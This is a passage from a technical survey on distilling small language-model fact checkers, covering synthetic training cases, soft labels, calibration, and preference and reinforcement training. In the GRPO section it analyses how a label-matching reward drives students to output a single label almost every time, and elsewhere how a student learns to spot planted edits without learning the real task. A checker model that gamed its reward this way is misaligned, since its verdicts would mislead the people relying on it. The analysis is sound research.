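### Near-identical pairs with opposite labels

A student can pick up shortcuts from ordinary training data. For example, if most unsupported claims are about a different subject from their documents, the student can do well by comparing subjects. Comparing subjects doesn't help with the stadium pairs, because all four articles are about the same caravan and stadium.

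Suppose that a checker computes a score $z = w \cdot \phi(D,c)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features of the document $D$ and claim $c$, and $w$ gives their weights. The last layer of many neural networks works in this way. Let $D'$ be the document with a sentence missing. To label both cases correctly, the checker has to score $D$ above the threshold and $D'$ below it, which requires

$$w \cdot \left[\phi(D,c) - \phi(D',c)\right] > 0$$

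Features with the same value in both documents, such as the subject, the names and most of the shared vocabulary, can't separate the two cases. Training therefore has to sharpen the decision boundary by putting weight on features that respond to the missing sentence. The documents differ least in the second procedure, where they are identical except for one sentence. In the first, GPT-4 rewrites the whole article each time, so the wording changes too.

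The same article also appears with both labels. The article without the old capacity supports fact 1 but not fact 2, so the student can't learn to trust or distrust an article as a whole. The student could still do better than chance by rejecting longer claims, because before filtering, a claim made of $k$ facts is unsupported by $2k$ of the $2l+1$ articles. For the stadium claim, that is two of the five articles for a single fact and four of the five for both facts.

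To test whether the full procedures were necessary, *MiniCheck* also built 7,000 simpler cases for each one. For one set, GPT-4 wrote an article supporting a claim, then edited it slightly so that it no longer supported the whole claim. For the other, GPT-4 changed a few words in a correct summary. Students trained on the simple cases didn't learn to combine facts across sentences, and the student trained on edited summaries scored below chance on new cases from the claim-to-document procedure. Students trained on either of the full procedures did well on cases from the other. All of these tests used synthetic cases, so they don't show how the simpler data would have affected performance on real errors.

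### Sizes, ablation and label quality

*MiniCheck*'s synthetic data is small:

| | Claim to document | Document to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Different claims | 2,004 | 1,392 |
| Different documents | 1,188 | 4,967 |
| Average document length | 189 words | 164 words |
| Unsupported | 42% | 65% |

The researchers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset whose human writers tried to fool existing models. They took only examples that had fooled the models, and found that using more of ANLI didn't help. The full training set has 35,000 examples, less than 1% of the 4.7 million used to train AlignScore, an earlier small checker.

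In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a system to see how much each contributes. Here the student is Flan-T5, the 770-million-parameter model, and the score is balanced accuracy averaged over ten human-labelled test sets:

| Training data | Balanced accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 74.7 | |
| Without claim-to-document cases | 72.7 | −2.0 |
| Without document-to-claim cases | 71.5 | −3.2 |
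| ANLI only | 59.9 | −14.8 |

Either set of 7,000 cases recovers most of the loss, and adding the other set gains only two or three more points. The checker seems to learn largely the same skill from both procedures.

The drop of 14.8 points somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because all these scores use a fixed threshold of 0.5. With the threshold tuned for each test set, the student trained only on ANLI reached 69.1 and the full one 75.1, a gap of 6 points. More than half of the original gap therefore came from a badly placed threshold. The larger gap still matters in practice, because a developer with no labelled data for a new kind of document can't tune the threshold.

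Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each procedure by hand and agreed on final labels after discussion. The automatic labels matched the final labels in 80% of the claim-to-document cases and 78% of the document-to-claim cases, while individual annotators matched them in 85% and 88%. With 40 examples, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Some disagreements were matters of interpretation. For example, one claim was that a couple married in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the article says only that they lived there after the wedding.

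About a fifth of the labels therefore seem wrong or debatable, which is no better than the 11% error rate experts found when FLAN-PaLM labelled existing summaries directly. The two figures come from different tasks and small samples, but they suggest that label accuracy is not the main advantage of building cases from scratch. The advantage more likely comes from how difficult the cases are and how they are paired.

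### Claims that need several steps

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) measured one way in which these synthetic claims differ from real ones. They used GPT-4o to turn each document into a graph of entities and relations, then counted how many connected relations, or hops, a checker needs to verify a claim. For example, a document may state in one place that the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks a liver enzyme, and in another that this enzyme breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Verifying the claim that clarithromycin can raise simvastatin levels then takes two hops.

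They compared *MiniCheck*'s document-to-claim cases with answers that six LLMs had written from documents:

| Hops | *MiniCheck* cases | Descriptions of data | News summaries | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| 3 or more | 6.4% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

Real claims need three or more hops about three times as often. This is probably partly because *MiniCheck* splits its summaries into smaller claims, while Lei and colleagues left the LLMs' sentences whole. The comparison covers only supported claims, because an unsupported claim may have no path through the document's graph.

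To create harder cases, Lei and colleagues choose a chain of three or four relations in the graph and have GPT-4o write a claim that covers all of them. GPT-4o then deletes one of those relations from the document, which makes the claim unsupported. No LLM judges whether a claim is supported, so the labels aren't limited by an LLM's skill as a checker, but they do depend on GPT-4o deleting the relation everywhere it occurs. This method produced 2,068 examples from the same news articles that *MiniCheck* used. Another 14,646 came from public sets of multi-step questions, with each question and its answer rewritten as a claim.

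Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, build training cases by linking facts across documents. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, extracts a fact from a Wikipedia page, asks a question about it, and answers it from another page. For example, if the first fact is that computers can execute programs, the next question might be what a program is. After several rounds, the model writes a statement that draws on all the collected facts. For negative cases, it either removes some of the supporting pages or changes a detail so that the statement contradicts the pages.

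The procedure yielded 25,200 examples, which Seo and colleagues added to 57,000 from ANLI to train an eight-billion-parameter checker called ClearCheck. They also trained a version on ANLI alone:

| Test set | ANLI only (macro-F1) | With multi-step cases (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| CoverBench (tables and other complex formats) | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| HoVer (multi-step claims based on Wikipedia) | 75.6 | 81.0 |
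| SciFact (scientific claims) | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Eleven sets, mostly of claims by language models | 80.8 | 81.1 |

The new cases helped most on tests designed to require complex reasoning. On the eleven sets of mostly model-written claims, the gain was only 0.3 points. This doesn't fit well with the idea that small checkers make mistakes on ordinary LLM output mainly because they were trained on too few multi-step cases. The eight-billion-parameter model used here, which was trained on a large model's reasoning as well as its answers, may also have less to gain from synthetic cases than *MiniCheck*'s much smaller student.

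### Planting errors by type

Most of the unsupported cases so far come from removing evidence. The alternative is to leave the document unchanged and put an error into the claim. *HAD* (2025) does this by having GPT-4o alter correct outputs according to a list of error types. GPT-4o also checks the results, and 82.3% pass, which leaves 90,088 examples.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller set with much more information in each example. Its pipeline has five stages. An LLM first summarizes a news or Wikipedia article, and another finds the sentences that support each statement in the summary. Three LLMs vote on whether the support is sufficient, and a statement that fails goes back for rewriting. An LLM then plans an error of a given type, explains it and writes the altered statement. Finally, the pipeline assembles the results into a sentence-by-sentence report with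 the evidence, the error type, an explanation and a correction.

The 15,660 training examples come from 1,263 articles. Of these, 3,489 contain no planted error, and the rest are divided among six types:

| Type | Examples | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 2,946 | A forecast that takings "should" reach $9 billion becomes a statement that they did |
| Entity | 1,998 | An actress's last role was in a different play |
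| Circumstance | 1,386 | 10 students and 2 teachers killed becomes 2 students and 10 teachers |
| Co-reference | 2,889 | The newspaper, instead of the district attorney, fails to return requests for comment |
| Discourse link | 1,495 | The order of two events is reversed |
| Extrinsic | 1,457 | A man in the story becomes a "renowned swordsman", which the article never mentions |

A human check of 100 examples found no problems in 78. Most of the planted errors were valid, but three were not errors, one had the wrong type and one had a wrong explanation. Six examples had incomplete evidence. The most common problem, found in 11 examples, was a statement marked as supported that contained a real error. This was also the main weakness of FLAN-PaLM's labels. Verifying a deliberate change is easier than guaranteeing that the rest of an LLM's text is correct.

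For a checker with three labels, the choice between removing evidence and planting errors matters because it affects how many training cases get each label. Removing a sentence of evidence usually turns entail into neutral. Swapping a name or number usually produces a contradiction, while adding an outside detail produces a neutral case. *MiniCheck* and *FactCG* merge neutral and contradict, so they don't need to control the balance between the two. A developer of a medical checker does, and could use both methods to produce as many contradictions as necessary.

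### Planted errors and real ones

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish three sources of errors in test data. Natural errors occur in ordinary model output, semi-natural errors occur when researchers set up conditions to provoke them, and synthetic errors are ones researchers construct. A checker's score on one kind of error doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In line with this distinction, *MiniCheck* trains on synthetic cases but leaves two well-known sets of planted errors out of its benchmark because the errors were "unnatural".

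Bai and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They tested the same checkers on their own planted errors and on FRANK, a set of summaries in which people had marked the real errors of summarization models. The scores are balanced accuracy with two labels:

| Checker | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| InFi-Checker (Llama, 8B) | 93.7 | 78.9 |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen, 8B) | 93.5 | 80.8 |
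| FactCG | 87.6 | 66.7 |
| ClearCheck | 81.4 | 70.2 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| o3, prompted | 87.3 | 76.0 |

The two InFi-Checkers, which trained on planted errors of exactly this kind, score 13 to 15 points lower on the real errors in FRANK. The three prompted LLMs had no such training and still lose 11 to 13 points, so the training shouldn't be blamed for the whole drop. FRANK is probably a harder or noisier test.

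The change in the ranking is more worrying. FactCG beats MiniCheck by 19 points on planted errors but loses to it by 4 on real ones, so a developer who used a planted test to choose between them would pick the worse checker for real summaries. Claim length may explain some of this, because the claims in the planted test are unusually long and MiniCheck was designed for single sentences.

Naming the type of error transfers much less well than detecting it. The Qwen version averages 92.3% across error types on the planted-error test but only 38.7% on FRANK. The FRANK figure is somewhat too low because many FRANK summaries contain several types of error and the checker tends to name just one.

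A further experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that planted errors can even do harm. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same 15,660 examples but reduced the target to two labels, without the evidence, types, explanations or corrections. The last column averages macro-F1 over six sets of real model output:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Planted errors | Six sets of real output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 51.2 | 73.6 |
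| Trained on two labels only | 82.7 | 69.9 |
| Trained on the full reports | 92.3 | 83.7 |

Training with two labels raised the student's score on planted errors by more than 30 points but lowered its score on real output by almost 4, so improvement on planted errors doesn't guarantee improvement on real output. The student had apparently learned to recognize the planted changes. Training with the full reports raised both scores. The reports add error types, evidence and explanations all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

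A student might also learn the style of the model that planted the errors. To test this, Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 plant a new set of errors. The InFi-Checkers' average accuracy across error types fell from 91–92% to 81–82%, but o3's fell further, from 61% to 45%, so the new errors were probably harder to detect in general. In *HalluPeer*, using a different model to plant the errors changed detection F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02.

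*HalluPeer* also trained a detector only on planted errors and tested it on the 1,161 real reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine errors, although with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If each review counts once, that means about 250 false alarms, and only about one in 14 flagged reviews contained a real error.

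## How the student is trained

Once the training cases are ready, the developer chooses either an encoder or a small generative model as the student. An encoder turns the claim and the evidence together into a list of numbers, which a classification layer converts into a score for each label. Encoder checkers usually have a few hundred million parameters. A small generative model works like a chatbot and has roughly 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It writes its label as text and can also write a rationale, a short explanation of the label.

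### Encoders and small generative models

If $h$ is the encoder's list of numbers for a claim and its evidence, the classification layer computes a score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The check takes a single pass through the model. A generative model needs roughly one pass for each token it writes, so a 200-token rationale takes about 200 sequential passes.

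Encoders are also accurate for their size. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained encoders and generative models of equal size on the same data and tested them on MNLI, a standard entailment test. The encoder with 400 million parameters got 91.3% right, compared with 88.2% for the generative model of the same size and 89.9% for a generative model with a billion parameters. One likely reason is that an encoder can process each word using the words on both sides of it, while a generative model uses only the words that come before.

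What an encoder usually gives up is input length. Many encoder checkers descend from models that learned on pairs of single sentences, so their developers cut long evidence into chunks. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *ENOKI*, check each fact against every chunk and keep the highest entailment score. But if a claim needs one fact from the first chunk and another from the fifth, no single chunk supports it. More chunks also give more chances of a false match. If a checker wrongly accepts an unsupported claim on 2% of chunks, and these errors are independent, then with 16 chunks it accepts the claim

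$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$$

of the time.

Small generative models can take much longer inputs. The student in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) has four billion parameters and accepts up to 32,768 tokens. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, argue that such models don't need documents split into chunks, and the longest documents in their tests weren't consistently the hardest. But those documents average only 400 to 560 tokens, and a set of retrieved medical passages can be several times longer.

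Encoders also need a threshold. Ye and colleagues compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with thresholds tuned for each dataset on FacTax-Benchmark, a collection of news and dialogue summaries. Tuning raised the balanced accuracy of MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter student from 66.9 to 74.8, and that of FactCG from 67.0 to 71.0. A generative model that writes "yes" or "no" doesn't need a threshold, but the developer then has to look at the probability of the label token to trade missed errors against false alarms.

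The main reason to accept a slower, generative student is that it can write a rationale pointing to the sentence that supports or contradicts the claim, while an encoder returns only a number. The evidence on whether writing a rationale also improves accuracy looks mixed. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), where models have to mark the exact words that are wrong, Qwen3-4B's F1 rose from 0.298 to 0.442 when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it often marked errors in correct text. Ye and colleagues found the opposite when they compared two versions of the same small model on LLM-AggreFact, the current eleven-dataset version of MiniCheck's benchmark. The "thinking" version used eight times as many tokens as the ordinary one but scored lower, at 73.1 against 75.6.

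These results are compatible because the ordinary version in the second comparison also reasoned step by step, following short instructions. Some reasoning seems to help, but long, open-ended reasoning may use more compute without helping further.

### Hard labels and soft labels

The simplest way to train either kind of student is to minimize the cross-entropy on the teacher's hard labels. If $y$ is the label that the teacher chose and $p_y$ is the probability that the student gives it, the loss for one claim is

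$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\log p_y$$

Soft labels contain more information because they include a probability for every label. Let $q_k$ be the teacher's probabilities and $p_k$ the student's. A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens both sets, which gives the less likely labels more influence:

$$q_k^{(T)} = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_k q_k^{(T)} \log \frac{q_k^{(T)}}{p_k^{(T)}}$$

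The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that flattening produces.

For example, suppose that a passage mildly discourages a treatment without ruling it out. The teacher thinks "neutral" is the best label and "contradict" the next best:

| | Entail | Neutral | Contradict | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss, $T=1$ | Soft-label loss, $T=2$ |
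|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 | | | |
| Student A | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| Student B | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.223 | 0.166 | 0.371 |

The hard-label loss is the same for both students, even though student B ranks the two less likely labels in the wrong order. The soft-label loss penalizes this error, and does so more strongly at a temperature of 2, where the teacher's probabilities become 0.13, 0.60 and 0.27. In medicine, a checker that splits its probability between "neutral" and "entail" is more dangerous than one that splits it between "neutral" and "contradict".

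Hard labels also make a student over-confident, because their loss reaches zero only when the student gives the chosen label a probability of 1. Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FIRST*, measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted a model's $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\right|$$

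They trained students with seven billion parameters on general question sets. The teacher was also over-confident after fine-tuning, so in one version they first corrected its probabilities with a temperature that they had chosen on held-out questions:

| Training target | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Accuracy | BoolQ: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 11.8 | 79.9% | 6.5 | 82.5% |
| Teacher's soft labels | 9.4 | 78.9% | 4.0 | 85.3% |
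| Corrected soft labels | 2.9 | 80.8% | 4.0 | 85.7% |

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, is closer to fact checking than CommonsenseQA is. On BoolQ, the soft labels alone produced all of the improvement in calibration, while on CommonsenseQA most of it came from correcting the teacher. Shum and colleagues stored probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position to save disk space. A fact checker needs only three numbers per claim, so storage is hardly an issue.

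### When the teacher returns no usable probabilities

Commercial interfaces don't always provide the model's probabilities for its answers. A developer can ask the model to write out probabilities, as Ji and colleagues do with GPT-4.1, but these are generated text. They may not match the probability with which the model would choose each label, let alone how often it is right.

Asking the model several times gives a more direct estimate. If GPT-4.1 labels a claim "neutral" in seven of ten calls and "contradict" in three, the soft label is 0.7 for "neutral", 0.3 for "contradict" and 0 for the remaining label. The standard error of the 0.7 is about 0.14. Ten calls cost ten times as much as one, so it makes sense to repeat the call mainly for claims where the first two or three answers differ.

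The calls can also use different wordings of the prompt. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, average a teacher's probabilities over several prompts, with a weight $w_n$ for each:

$$\bar q_k = \sum_n w_n\, q_k^{(n)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \bar q_k \log p_k$$

Their student needs one pass, while the teacher needs one per prompt, and a version of the student ran 11 to 36 times faster even though both models were the same size. Averaging over the prompts loses some information. A soft label of 0.5 for both "neutral" and "contradict" could mean that every prompt produced an even split, or that half produced a confident "neutral" and half a confident "contradict".

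Repeated calls to the teacher don't correct its systematic errors, because it gives the same wrong label each time. An alternative that needs fewer calls is to train the student on hard labels, then correct its confidence using a few hundred human-labelled claims.

### Training on rationales

A generative student can learn to copy the teacher's rationale as well as its label. If the rationale and label together consist of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and $x$ is the prompt with the claim and evidence, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

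$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

In a 200-token response, the label may account for only one term in the training loss. A student can therefore learn to write in the teacher's style and still reach the wrong verdict.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher try each example up to four times and keeps the first rationale that ends in the correct label, to exclude wrong rationales from the training data. In one test, predicting hospital readmissions from discharge summaries, its four-billion-parameter student reached a macro-F1 of 62.0, compared with 59.7 for the prompted large model. Like the *FaithLens* filter, this filter needs labels from another source, so it mainly suits cases built from scratch.

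Preference training shows the student a better response $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$ to the same prompt. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of the better response by 5 and lowering that of the worse one by 5 reduces the loss to 0.31. Supervised training only shows the student what to write, whereas DPO also makes specific mistakes less likely.

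### One student to split, another to check

Ye and colleagues combine both kinds of training. Their teacher is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and they train two students with 0.6 billion each. One splits claims into atomic facts and the other checks the facts. They split the work in two partly because the teacher did worse when it had to do both steps in one response, scoring 74.4 instead of 76.3 on LLM-AggreFact.

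The first student learned from about 70,000 sentences that the teacher had split into an average of three facts each. It learned the task well, since replacing its facts with the teacher's raised the final score by only 0.8 points on FacTax-Benchmark and 0.1 on LLM-AggreFact.

For the second student, the teacher wrote rationales by following a routine that language learners use in true-or-false reading tests:

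1. Does the document mention the subject and object of the fact?
2. Does it support what the fact says about each of them?
3. Does it state the relation between them?
4. If anything is still open, can the reader infer it from the document?

Suppose a document says ice can turn into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", and the fact to check is that vapour can turn into ice. The document mentions both vapour and ice but doesn't state this relation directly, so the fact is still undecided after step 3. At step 4 the checker can reverse both changes and accept the fact, which a checker that stopped at step 3 would wrongly reject.

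To get enough unsupported facts, Ye and colleagues had an LLM change the subject, object, details or verb of existing facts. They then trained the student on about 32,000 rationales. In the second stage, they kept only the cases that the student still got wrong and the teacher got right. Each DPO pair had the teacher's response as the preferred one and the student's mistake as the rejected one. They lowered the learning rate to a thousandth of its earlier value so that the student wouldn't lose what it had learned.

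| Checker, 0.6 billion parameters | FacTax-Benchmark | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| After supervised training | 67.2 | 71.3 |
| After DPO | 72.6 | 73.6 |

The scores are balanced accuracy. One table in the paper lists the middle score on FacTax-Benchmark as 64.8, but the nine test sets average 67.2. Supervised training produced most of the improvement. DPO added 5.4 points on FacTax-Benchmark, though about two fifths of that came from one test set, SummEval, where the score rose from 69.3 to 88.3. The average gain on the other eight was 3.7 points.

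The student depends heavily on training examples that resemble its test data. Its supervised examples came from the development portions of the same two benchmarks. When Ye and colleagues left out the LLM-AggreFact examples, the student's score on that benchmark after supervised training fell from 71.3 to 62.1. So a developer should not expect a score of 73.6 on medical claims without medical training data.

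A comparison with encoders also weakens the case for such a small generative model. FactCG, with 0.4 billion parameters, scores 75.6 on LLM-AggreFact without a tuned threshold. The generative student beats the small encoders on FacTax-Benchmark at the fixed threshold, but MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter student overtakes it when MiniCheck's threshold is tuned. The generative student mainly adds rationales, which are useful for finding errors. Ye and colleagues noticed from them that their checkers were sometimes too strict, rejecting facts over small differences in wording.

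### Where the worse rationale comes from

Bergeron and colleagues build preference pairs that don't depend on the student's mistakes. For each of 86,024 synthetic claims, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one. They remove a pair if the large model's label differs from the claim's intended label, or if either of two other LLMs prefers the small model's response. This leaves 75,360 pairs.

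Their training method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), does supervised and preference training in one stage and needs no frozen copy of the student:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1-p(y \mid x)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the preference part. The method raised the average balanced accuracy of Qwen3-4B on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8 to 75.7. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, and by 8.8 on ClaimVerify, a set of answers from search engines. It barely changed on average across the other nine sets, and fell on five of them.

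The choice of worse responses may be part of the reason. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.0 on the benchmark with Bergeron and colleagues' prompt, below the 50 that guessing would give, so many of its responses were probably unusable. Learning to avoid obviously bad text doesn't teach a student much about close cases. Ye and colleagues' pairs contain errors that the student still makes, which seems a better use of preference training, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

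Preference training may also improve the rationale less than the label. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that DPO on whole responses changed the final answers faster than the reasoning before them. Training on preferences between final answers alone reduced invented content about as much as training on whole responses. A checker could therefore become more accurate while its rationales remain unreliable.

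### MedRAGChecker's recipe

Ji and colleagues use the simpler approach of supervised training on GPT-4.1's labels. Their students are generative models that output only the label, so they are slower than a small encoder but much faster than a model that writes rationales.

To save memory they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small correction to its weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

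$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The rank $r$ is 8. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but $B$ and $A$ together contain only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

| Setting | Supervised training | Later GRPO experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 1 |
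| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Prompts per update | 32 | 16 |
| Maximum input | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| LoRA rank and scale | 8 and 16 | 8 and 16 |
| Answers sampled per claim | None | 4 |

Everything runs on one Nvidia A100 graphics card with 80 GB of memory. The students that extract claims have an input limit of 2,048 tokens, twice that of the other students, although their input is only a question and an answer.

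### Rewarding agreement with the teacher

Ji and colleagues then tried to bring the students closer to GPT-4.1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each claim, the student writes four answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its label matches GPT-4.1's and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

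and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A penalty discourages the student from moving too far from its supervised version.

The experiment failed. The table shows what share of claims received each label before and after GRPO, without the knowledge graph. The paper calls the entail share "faithfulness" and the contradict share "hallucination", and the neutral share is whatever remains:

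| Student | Entail | Neutral | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 62.3% → 24.0% | 17.0% → 0% | 20.7% → 76.0% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 67.3% → 75.1% | 8.4% → 0% | 24.3% → 24.9% |
| Meditron3-8B | 52.7% → 32.6% | 32.7% → 0.7% | 14.6% → 66.7% |

All three students almost stopped using "neutral", and two of them labelled most claims as contradicted. GPT-4.1 labels 68.1% of the claims in Med-Qwen2-7B's answers as entailed, so rewarding this student for agreeing with the teacher moved its labels much further from the teacher's. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the same 62.3% for the three students combined. But Ji and colleagues also report that Med-Qwen2-7B's overall accuracy fell substantially, and they use only the supervised students in their main results.

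A matching reward can push a student towards one label even when the labels are balanced. Suppose the student can't distinguish between certain claims, of which GPT-4.1 labels 60% "contradict" and 40% "neutral". Let $c$ be the probability that the student answers "contradict", with "neutral" as the only alternative. The two training methods then have different targets:

$$\text{cross-entropy: } -0.6\log c - 0.4\log(1-c) \qquad\qquad \text{expected reward: } 0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$$

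Cross-entropy is lowest at $c = 0.6$, so supervised training preserves the mix. The expected reward is highest at $c = 1$, so the best strategy is to answer "contradict" every time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the steps but not their direction. If the penalty is a KL divergence from the supervised student with weight $\beta$, the best value of $c$ satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\, e^{0.2/\beta}$$

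The student would output "contradict" 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and almost 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

Rare labels have a further disadvantage. If all four answers earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the student learns nothing from that claim. A student that gives the right label 5% of the time will miss it in all four answers with probability $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) found that GRPO also gives weaker updates to correct tokens that have become less likely during training. *TARS* (2026), which applies GRPO to image recognition, notes that the method does not adjust for how common each class is and can leave a model biased towards the frequent ones.

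A drift towards the most common label can't fully explain MedRAGChecker's result, however, because the label that disappeared was neutral, and the students' scores by label suggest that most of the reference labels were neutral. The cause may be a token limit. During GRPO, Ji and colleagues cut off each sampled answer after three tokens, but allowed four in evaluation. A label that needed a fourth token could never have earned the reward.

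Reinforcement learning has worked better with other designs. Zhou and colleagues leave out claims whose sampled answers all earn the same reward and balance the labels in each batch. This raised their student's macro-F1 on hospital readmissions from 62.0 to 65.2. *TARS* instead gives more weight to updates for rare and difficult classes.

Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, change the reward itself. One student writes an explanation $e$ of how good a response is, and another uses it to predict the rating that a person gave. The first student's reward is the log-probability of that human rating:

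$$R(e) = \log p(\text{human rating} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{response}, e)$$

This training improved the correlation with human ratings in all four tasks, for example from 0.66 to 0.71 for ratings of attempts to draw harmful instructions from a chatbot. The tasks use ratings instead of entailment labels, so the result may not carry over to fact checking. But the logarithm removes the incentive to favour a single label. In the 60/40 example, the expected reward becomes $0.6\log c + 0.4\log(1-c)$, which is highest at $c = 0.6$, the value the student had already learned in supervised training.

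## How much overall accuracy is lost

Developers can score a distilled checker against its teacher's labels or against human labels. Agreement with the teacher, called fidelity, is easy to measure because the teacher can label as many test claims as the developer wants. Agreement with people matters more to anyone who relies on the checker, but measuring it requires human labels. The two scores can differ by ten points or more.

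### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Let $t$ be the share of claims that the teacher gets wrong, $s$ the share that the student gets wrong, and $d$ the share on which the two give different labels. Three observations link these rates:

- If the student is wrong about a claim, either the teacher is wrong too or the two differ, so $s \le t + d$.
- If the teacher is wrong, either the student is wrong too or the two differ, so $t \le s + d$.
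- If the two differ, at least one of them is wrong, so $d \le s + t$.

Together they give

$$|t - d| \;\le\; s \;\le\; t + d$$

for any number of labels. The range is often wide. The commercial judge that Chen and colleagues tested on long documents disagreed with the human labels 25.1% of the time. A student that matched 90% of that judge's labels could be wrong on anything from 15.1% to 35.1% of the claims.

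Where the student falls in this range depends on which labels it changes. If it spoils a correct label on a share $b$ of the claims and corrects a wrong one on a share $c$, then

$$s = t + b - c$$

The student's error reaches its upper limit when the student disagrees with the teacher only where the teacher is right. A student that learns the teacher's general pattern without its occasional errors will have a larger $c$, which may be how the student in *TrueTeacher* outperformed FLAN-PaLM. If there are two labels and the disagreements are independent of whether the teacher is right, the student's error is $t + d - 2td$, or about 30% in the example above.

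For MedRAGChecker, whose test labels come from GPT-4.1, only $d$ is known, so the bound puts no limit on the students' error rate.

### A student of GPT-5

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) measured all three rates on the same cases, though for a related task. Its judge compares a how-to procedure written by a language model with a reference procedure from the web, and decides whether the model's procedure contains a critical failure, a flaw that would keep the reader from reaching the goal. For example, one set of instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment fails because it skips the 30 days that the co-owners have to say whether they want to buy it.

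Chang and colleagues produced How2Judge by training Qwen3-8B on 73,000 judgements from the teacher model, GPT-5. They also had three people label 200 procedures that were not in the training data, and used the majority label as the reference.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and the human majority | 83.0% | 166 |
| How2Judge and GPT-5 | 90.5% | 181 |
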